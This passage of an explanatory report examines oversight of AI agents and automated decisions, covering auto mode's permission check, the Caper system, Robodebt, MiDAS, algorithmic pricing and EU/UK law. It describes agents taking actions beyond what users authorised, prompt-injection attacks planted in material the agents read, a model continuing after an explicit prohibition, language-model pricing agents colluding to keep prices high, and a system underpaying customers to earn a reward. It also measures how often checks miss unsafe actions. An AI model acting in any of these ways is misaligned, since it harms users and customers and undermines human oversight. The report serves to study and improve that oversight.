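The August 2026 post also compares what happened in real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

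Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or working on less dangerous projects. Either difference could lower their rate whether or not the check helped. The bias could also run the other way, because auto mode lets agents work for longer and each session may have offered more opportunities for harm.

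The comparison also has the weakness of covering only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 of the flagged sessions would be harmful under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of sessions in each mode or the share flagged, so readers can't calculate the overall rates.

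"Manual approval" may not mean a person approved every action, either. The post doesn't say whether the comparison excluded users whose permission rules let commands run without approval. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and counting serious harm in all their sessions, much as the MASAI researchers did with mammograms.

### An independent test with ambiguous instructions

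In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on instructions that were hard to interpret. They wrote 128 maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests named one target exactly, while others referred vaguely to a whole group. For every request, they fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised and which the agent had to leave alone.

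The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81%:

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the check | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Never sent to the check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Part of the result comes from the design of auto mode, which permits some kinds of action without a check. Of the 253 actions, 93 were of those kinds. If auto mode had checked them too, and had missed unsafe actions at the same 70% rate, it would still have let through about 36 of the 51 unsafe actions among them.

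The 17% and the 81% measure different things, and Ji and colleagues say that the two rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic's 52 actions were cases from everyday work in which an agent had overreached and somebody had noticed. Ji and colleagues designed tasks in which the permitted and forbidden targets were easy to confuse, such as two jobs with similar names belonging to different people. In the same way, the retailer's clerks would catch a smaller share of fraud if their test used only well-forged receipts.

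The 81% shows that the check was unreliable on instructions that left the exact target open, which people often give, but it doesn't mean that auto mode misses four out of five dangerous actions in normal use. In high-risk settings, the check blocked more of the unsafe actions, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

With auto mode, the agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 when the same model ran without any permission checks. With one attempt at each task, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

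The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and auto mode as it worked in April 2026, before the changes Anthropic described in August. The tasks were artificial, and another AI model judged whether each action was safe. A person who reviewed 50 of those judgments agreed with 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

### Checking what a command does

If a command's text doesn't reveal its effects, the check can observe them before they become permanent. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that does this for commands:

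1. It saves the state of the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected and records what the command reads, changes and tries to send.
3. It gives a short report of these effects to an AI model, along with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. If not, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

The test used 102 tasks in which a program also damaged a protected file, and 102 matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. When an AI model saw the whole conversation but no report of effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With the report, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%, mostly because the model no longer had to guess the effects.

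Wu and colleagues also compared Caper with auto mode inside Claude Code. On these dangerous tasks, replacing auto mode's check with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a separate set of 682 tasks, the same change reduced them from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent and the model behind auto mode's check both came from companies other than Anthropic, so these results are better evidence about the design than about the error rates Anthropic's customers would see. The researchers were also testing their own system.

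Caper can't undo an e-mail or payment once it is sent, so the trial run has no network connection. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs.

Observing effects also makes numerical limits useful again. Suppose an agent at the retailer proposes a database command to remove closed accounts. The retailer could first run it on a copy of the database and count the accounts it deletes. If the retailer expects about 300 deletions and the command deletes 40,000 of its 50,000 accounts, a limit of 500 would block the command without software having to interpret it.

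### How users supervise agents as they gain experience

Anthropic also studied how people supervise agents over time, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

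Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. But people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start.

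More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The figures don't show how often users stepped in before harm occurred, or how often they missed harm.

Claude stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that confidently misreads an instruction is unlikely to ask. The Decoder reports that on Anthropic's public interface for developers, some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones.

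Users' permission rules show the same pattern. As of June 2026, 5% of active command-line users let the agent run any command without asking, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Nearly everyone who had written a rule to allow commands had written a very broad one. The share of users with such broad rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

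Some of these users may have been working in isolated test environments, where broad permissions can be reasonable. But the numbers are also some evidence that people who get too many prompts will remove the limit that causes them. A developer can often do this in a settings file, whereas the retailer's clerks can't raise the refund limit to shorten their own queue. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

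### Evidence from other developers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automatic reviewer called Auto-review. Wu and colleagues report that, by default, the agent works inside a restricted workspace and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Codex therefore relies more on a fixed boundary and less on checking individual actions.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products against instructions that an attacker had planted in material the agent reads. The testers made 720 attempts against each model:

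| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the check | Attacks that succeeded with the check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is much less informative about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

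Lim and Neo tested how agents from three other developers behave when they have a chance to overreach. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had an AI model play the user from that point. They repeated this for three scenarios and three models, for a total of 900 tests. A second AI model scored each agent from 1 (stayed within its instructions) to 10.

The averages were low and close together: 1.53 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. About seven in ten tests received the lowest score. But the share of tests in which an agent did what the researchers were looking for ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario. An organisation that tested its agent in only one kind of situation could get a completely wrong impression of how it behaves.

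In one scenario, Lim and Neo added a written instruction explicitly prohibiting the behaviour. Two of the models stopped completely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued. An organisation can't assume that every model will follow a written limit, which is another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

Enforcing limits makes agents less successful and more expensive to run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same 89 programming tasks with and without security restrictions of the kind companies use. Under the strictest set, the models' success rates fell by between 7 and 18 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the restrictions prohibited. Blocked agents often kept trying until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A company that sets tight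 limits should therefore also limit how long an agent may keep trying, and make it easy for the agent to report that it can't finish.

### Extending an agent's autonomy in stages

An organisation can give an agent more freedom in some places than in others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing with three levels of autonomy. At the default level, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it needs the user's confirmation to change most files elsewhere or to submit a computing job. This boundary helps protect the limits themselves, because files outside the project can include the agent's own permission settings.

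*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) offers principles that support this approach. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the project, which includes a companion report on managing agents. Its ten principles include least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), tests before deployment, checks while the agent runs, the ability to interrupt it, and human oversight, which the limits do not replace.

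Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind the principles varies and that some, especially those for groups of agents working together, are still being researched. They also warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can make the oversight hard for people to understand and verify. Auto mode raises the same difficulty, because users no longer see each action the check lets through.

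The retailer could introduce an agent that corrects customers' accounts in three stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read accounts and propose corrections | Every change |
| 2 | Correct up to 50 delivery addresses a day, with the old ones saved | Merging or deleting accounts |
| 3 | Merge duplicate accounts after a trial run on a copy | Deleting accounts |

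Before moving from the first stage to the second, the retailer could require 598 audited address corrections without an error, which would support an error rate of no more than 0.5%. Those audits would not test account merging, so the third stage needs separate evidence. The retailer should return the agent to an earlier stage after a serious error, and repeat the tests if the supplier changes the model.

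Evidence is harder to gather for a check meant to stop rare, dangerous actions. To be 95% confident that the check misses no more than 5% of them, the retailer would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, its developers' agents would produce 59 dangerous actions in about three days, but somebody would have to find them among 59,000 actions.

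## What harm can occur while every decision stays within its limits?

An AI system can cause serious harm even when it does exactly what its owners approved, every decision stays within its limits, and the monitoring charts show nothing unusual.

### When the approved rule is wrong

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined what went wrong. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how the scheme calculated debts.

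A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared those figures with the earnings people had declared and required them to explain any difference online. If they didn't respond, couldn't explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and charged them for any benefit beyond what that average income would have allowed.

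Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. They correctly declare that they earned nothing while on benefits. Averaging spreads their $13,000 over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats them as having earned $500 in each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates a debt of $200 for each fortnight on benefits, or $2,600 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to $2,860, although the person owes nothing.

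Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Robodebt removed most of this work and left people to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. From September 2016, the system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

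Checking the system against its own rule revealed little, because the system followed the rule. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation and that another had misled a second department while preparing the original proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

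Managers monitored the scheme too, but according to passages from the inquiry's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, they measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. A review that produced a false debt therefore still increased both figures.

There had been warnings from the start. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In pilots the following year, only about 40% of people made contact, so the inquiry calculated that 60% of the planned reviews would produce probably inaccurate debts. A whistleblower said officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

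The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

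Random audits could have exposed the problem, but only if the auditors had used evidence from outside the system, such as payslips. Recalculating the average would have confirmed the false debt. If 60% of debts were wrong, the chance that ten randomly chosen debts would all be correct is about one in 10,000. A lawyer who did not answer to the officials promoting the scheme was needed to judge the separate question of whether the law allowed averaging at all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and considering a public body to audit such decisions.

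The old case-by-case review would have done much better, because officers collected the missing evidence. But at 20,000 files a year, they would have taken about 43 years to review the 866,857 cases the government first planned to pursue. Bringing people back would not have helped if they had followed the same rule. In 2015, the department ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures when people didn't respond.

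### What human involvement changed in Michigan

The US state of Michigan has published error rates for a similar system. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from that period that people had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

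| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 cases it had reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

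The table doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the computer may have sent them stronger cases. Even with an investigator involved, the agency reversed nearly half of the findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to show that they had worked while claiming benefits. The staff had not corrected this mistake, which was essentially the same as Robodebt's.

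Across the full review, most reversals concerned people who had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. An auditor who checked only for overpayments would have missed the false findings of fraud. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and that those affected will receive a $20 million settlement.

### Errors that cancel out

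Smaller errors can stay hidden even when the rule is right. Suppose a software update makes the retailer's refund system pay 200 additional invalid claims a day, at $40 each. Each refund is under the $200 limit, and the extra $8,000 a day doesn't break the $150,000 cap.

A control chart would catch this fault, because the share of requests granted rises from 30% to 32%, above the daily chart's upper limit of 31.4%. But suppose the same update also makes the system refuse 200 valid claims a day, again worth $40 each:

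| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requests granted | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Total paid | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Average payment | $40 | $40 |
| Additional wrong decisions | 0 | 400 |

Although the two kinds of error cancel out in every figure the retailer monitors, the retailer still pays $8,000 a day to customers it owes nothing, and another 200 customers together lose the same amount.

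Separate charts for each product may reveal the fault. Suppose all the wrongful payments are for electronics and all the wrongful refusals are for furniture, with 2,000 requests a day for each. The grant rate for electronics rises to 40% and the rate for furniture falls to 20%. Chance variation would rarely move either rate by more than about three points, so both charts signal within a day. Separate charts won't reveal the fault if the errors are spread evenly across products.

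Random audits work in either case. If the system previously made 100 mistakes a day, it now makes 500, and clerks who audit 100 decisions a day should find about 35 errors a week instead of seven. They need to count wrongful payments and wrongful refusals separately. If they reported only the average overpayment per decision, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the average would not change.

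Full review would correct more cases than the audits while the fault lasts. Clerks would correct 320 of the 400 new errors a day if they catch 80% of mistakes, or about 54 if they catch 13.6%. But full review takes about 100 times as much work, and the audits are enough to show within days that the update needs fixing. The retailer can then repair the system and reopen the decisions made since the update.

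### Unequal results that no single decision reveals

An AI system might refuse thousands of customers every day for an ordinary reason, such as "the description does not establish that the item was damaged". If it gives that reason more readily to customers who write in a second language, nobody can tell from a single refusal.

Suppose 8,000 of the daily requests come from customers writing in their first language and the other 2,000 from customers writing in a second language. The system grants 32% of requests from the first group and 22% from the second, so the overall rate is still 30%. The ten-point gap is more than nine times the typical chance variation for groups of this size, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

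However, the gap doesn't show whether the system treats the second group unfairly. Different numbers of valid claims could lie behind the same grant rates:

| Customers | Valid claims | Claims granted | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 2,560 of 8,000 | 2,560 | 0 |
| Second language, if fewer of their claims are valid | 440 of 2,000 | 440 | 0 |
| Second language, if the same share of their claims is valid | 640 of 2,000 | 440 | 200 |

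To find out which is true, the retailer has to audit refusals in the second group. If the system wrongly refused 200 customers, they make up about 13% of the group's 1,560 refusals, so a random sample of 100 should contain about 13 of them. If it made no mistakes, the sample will contain none. The auditors need to read the customers' language well, or they may reject the same valid claims as the system.

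Equal rates don't prove that the system is fair either. Suppose careless couriers serve the areas where most second-language customers live, so 40% of those customers' claims are valid. If the system grants 30% of claims in both groups, it still refuses at least 200 valid claims from second-language customers.

Comparing only similar requests can hide harm caused by the policy itself. Second-language customers may buy more clearance goods, which the retailer doesn't refund. The gap might then disappear when the retailer compares only requests for the same goods, which would show that the system applies the policy evenly. But the policy could still put these customers at a disadvantage without a good reason.

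Some disparities also reinforce themselves. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city that uses one system to coordinate its services. The system sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents, those officers record more incidents, and the new records appear to confirm the original prediction. Investment also moves towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. No single decision is clearly wrong. Santoro proposes limits on what the system may optimise, such as requiring it to balance efficiency against equity, because reviewing individual decisions comes too late to change the objective. The city is hypothetical, so the example doesn't show how often this harm occurs.

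Reviewing each decision would probably not reveal the language gap at the retailer. A clerk who handles 238 requests a day sees about 48 from second-language customers. At the lower rate, the system grants 10 or 11 of them instead of about 15, a difference that chance could easily produce in one day. A clerk who reads the second language might still approve some valid claims that the system would have refused. Clerks can also treat people unequally, so the retailer would need the same comparison of groups even if clerks made every decision.

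### Prices that rise together

The retailer controls its own refund system, but some harm comes from how different companies' systems interact. If two shops use software to set prices, each price can look reasonable even though both shops charge more than they would if they competed.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which actions earn the most over time. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. When one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for a while, then gradually returned to the higher level.

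Later experiments use the same market. Suppose each product costs $1 to make. According to Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two competing firms would charge about $1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about $1.92. The market's demand formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
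| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| First charges $1.60, second charges $1.92 | $41 | $17 |

At $1.92, either firm could earn more for one period by cutting its price. But if it expects the other to respond with a long price war, it will expect to earn more by keeping its price high. A limit on each firm's price would have to be close to $1.47 to prevent this. A company that monitors its own profits will see only good results.

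Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, German petrol stations, after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without any. Where there were only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. If the software had simply estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The researchers could not observe the algorithms themselves, and mistakes in identifying adopters would affect their estimates.

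Q-learning programs learn slowly and competitors can exploit them, but language models avoid both problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not tell it to cooperate or that its competitor was a computer. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The instructions included a price ceiling more than twice the monopoly price, so an agent could stay within it and still charge customers far too much.

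Small changes in the wording of instructions had large effects. Agents whose instructions repeated the aim of protecting profit earned close to what a monopolist would. Agents charged less when told that lower prices usually increase sales, though still more than the competitive price. When Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a warning to avoid price wars, those agents set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the reasoning in the notes affects prices. The main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

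The effect varies between models. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-focused wording, prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs but the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other wording, they exceeded the competitive level in 29% of runs and never reached the monopoly level. Adding a written warning to the instructions reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Charging agents for the expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another seller lowered them the most.

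How a company connects the model to the market can also affect prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a harsher market, where every customer buys from the cheaper seller. Most conventional algorithms eventually drove prices down to near cost. Language-model agents could keep prices high when they saw the full record of both firms' prices and chose one price each period. Competition pushed prices down when the agents worked from summaries of their own profits and only periodically updated a range of possible prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine these deployment choices as well as the model and its instructions.

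Agents may also avoid competing when they don't set prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell divided the market between them.

These experiments used simple markets with few sellers, so they don't show how much real customers overpay. They do suggest a way to test a pricing agent before using it. A company can run the agent against copies of itself and other common pricing programs in a simulated market where the company knows the competitive price. After launch, the company can see its competitors' prices but not their costs or software, and exchanging that information could break competition law. A competition authority can compare margins across many areas, as Assad and colleagues did, to see whether margins rise when competing sellers adopt similar software.

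A person who approved each price would probably do no better. A price of $1.90 looks normal beside a competitor's $1.92, and it earns the company a good profit. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting competitors. So a skilled reviewer might approve the prices that harm customers.

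### Splitting payments and stopping just below a threshold

People can also change their behaviour once they know where a limit is. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. In 2015, prosecutors charged Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, under this law, and he pleaded guilty. According to the indictment, he had made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 before bank staff questioned him about them in April 2012. From July that year to December 2014, he withdrew $952,000 in 106 withdrawals, all under $10,000 and averaging about $9,000.

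A running total could detect this pattern, which a limit on each withdrawal would miss. The smaller withdrawals came to about $32,000 a month, so a bank that flagged monthly totals above $20,000 would have noticed them quickly. At the retailer, a customer could split a false $600 claim into four refund requests of $150. A 30-day limit on total refunds per customer would stop this, unless the customer opened several accounts. The retailer could link accounts that share an address or payment card, but it might then mistake members of the same family for one person.

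Others may stop just below the threshold instead of splitting a claim. Statisticians look for this "bunching" by comparing the number of cases on either side. Suppose the retailer announces that requests above $200 will wait for a clerk, then counts requests between $190 and $210:

| | $190 to $200 | Above $200, up to $210 | Share at or below $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month before the announcement | 180 | 120 | 60% |
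| Month after the announcement | 225 | 75 | 75% |

The standard error of the difference between the two shares is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 300 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

The share rose by 15 points, about four standard errors. A rise that large would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The comparison with the earlier month is essential because many products cost $199, so some bunching is normal. If no earlier data exist, a method from Justin McCrary (2008) fits separate smooth curves to the numbers of cases below and above the threshold and tests whether the curves meet there. A sudden drop at the threshold suggests manipulation, but ordinary price points can also cause one.

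The test also can't identify which customers changed their behaviour. Some of the 225 requests are honest, so the retailer should audit a random sample of them before refusing anyone. It can also send a small random share of requests below $200 to clerks, so that no amount guarantees a payment without review.

An AI system can adapt in the same way as a customer. If the retailer rewards it for settling requests without a clerk, the system may offer $200 to a customer who is owed $240 for a coat. The payment is within the limit, but a customer who accepts it to avoid waiting loses $40. Comparing each payment with the price of the order would expose the underpayment.

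Reviewing each decision helps catch splitting only if the reviewer sees related transactions. A clerk has little reason to question one $150 claim but would probably question four from the same household in a week. Review can also teach people what to avoid, as when Hastert began making smaller withdrawals after bank staff asked him about the large ones.

### What monitoring takes for granted

Monitoring compares a system's behaviour with a specification, such as a limit or a policy, or with its past behaviour. It can't show that the specification or the past behaviour was right. Robodebt followed its specification, and a retailer that has always refused too many valid claims can keep a steady 30% grant rate for years. Missing outcomes and shifting baselines can make these comparisons unreliable, but even perfect data wouldn't show whether the standard was right. An audit has the same weakness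 if the auditor assumes the organisation's policy is right.

Santoro separates administrative errors, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from political ones, such as failing to decide openly how much fairness to give up for efficiency. Monitoring can find many administrative errors, but error rates can't be used alone to decide how many honest customers the retailer should turn away to stop one dishonest customer, because that depends on whose losses matter and how much.

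The retailer can still test its assumptions. Once a year, it could give several hundred old cases to people who did not write the policy and ask them to decide each one from the law and the original evidence, without seeing the policy or the system's answer. Where they disagree with the system, the retailer should check whether the policy is wrong before it blames the software. It should also include cases from customers who never appealed, and ask some of those customers for evidence missing from its records.

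## What do law and accountability still require for each person affected?

Audits can show that a system makes few mistakes, but a person it treats wrongly may still want someone to hear their case. For some decisions, the law entitles them to that. Most of these laws cover only decisions with serious effects, so a refused $35 refund would rarely qualify. If the retailer also sold furniture on credit and used an AI system to decide which customers could pay in instalments, the stricter rules for serious decisions would apply to that system.

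### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

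The retailer can therefore comply in two ways. It can have a clerk take a real part in every credit decision, so that the decision is no longer solely automated. Or it can rely on an exception, let the system decide, and provide a clerk for customers who ask for one.

The EU's Court of Justice made the first option harder to fake in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant, and a lender then refused the loan. The agency argued that it had only calculated a score and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never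 invokes it.

The judgment concerned a score from an outside company, but the same doubt arises when a clerk nearly always follows the retailer's own system. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a decision is automated when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is practical advice, and the EDPS says its document does not interpret the law.

In February 2025, the same court ruled on what an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

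In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were more cautious. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the change to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

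A later draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in June, keeps the right but clarifies the contract exception. Under its preamble, automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could make the same decision, a point some lawyers dispute. The retailer could therefore automate its credit decisions even if it had enough clerks to make them. If several automated methods worked equally well, it would have to choose the least intrusive one.

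The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a late-November summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Until the EU adopts an amendment, the existing Article 22 applies.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, replaces Article 22 with four new articles. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the old exceptions. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

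The organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they want it. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a clerk's routine click would probably not exempt the retailer's system from the rule.

In both the EU and the UK, the retailer can let its system decide and offer review by a person afterwards. In the EU, it must also show that an exception applies. The tighter conditions also apply in the UK if a customer explains missed payments by mentioning an illness and the system uses that fact. A system that reads customers' letters may use such facts even if the retailer didn't plan for it to.

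### Does the EU AI Act require a person at each decision?

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and welfare, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

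The oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation"
- stop the system

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve every output. Detecting anomalies and stopping the system are tasks for someone who monitors it. The power to reverse an output concerns individual cases, but a person can have that power without using it in every case.

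The article's last paragraph strengthens this reading. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers would hardly have needed this special rule if Article 14 already required individual review everywhere.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post by a contributor to a European Commission discussion forum, argues that this is too lenient for AI agents. The post, which is not an official view, gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action can look harmless, but in sequence they are a typical way to steal data. The post concludes that an organisation must evidence its oversight for every consequential action:

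1. Software permits the action, denies it or sends it to a person, and records why.
2. The risk score comes with a margin of uncertainty. A score of 0.4 that could plausibly be 0.35 to 0.45 calls for a different response from one that could be 0.15 to 0.85.
3. A log links the action to the agent, the decision and the evidence, in a form that reveals tampering.
4. The software updates its risk estimates as conditions change.

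A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that responsibility begins earlier, with whoever gave one agent all three permissions. Wehrung compared this to banking, where regulators rely on governance and audits instead of watching every keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, answered that banks do score every transaction for fraud and send a small share to people for review. He added that without a record of what the agent did, nobody outside the organisation can check whether the agent's permissions were justified.

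The post makes a good practical case for recording each action, but its legal claim goes beyond Article 14, which doesn't state that monitoring totals is insufficient. Article 14 also mainly governs how developers design a system, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to assign competent people to oversee it and to monitor how it works. The post recommends an open-source tool that would supply such records, so it isn't a neutral source. Even so, Sirkkavaara wants software to check every action and people to see only the riskiest. Under either side's reading, Article 14 doesn't require a person to review each decision.

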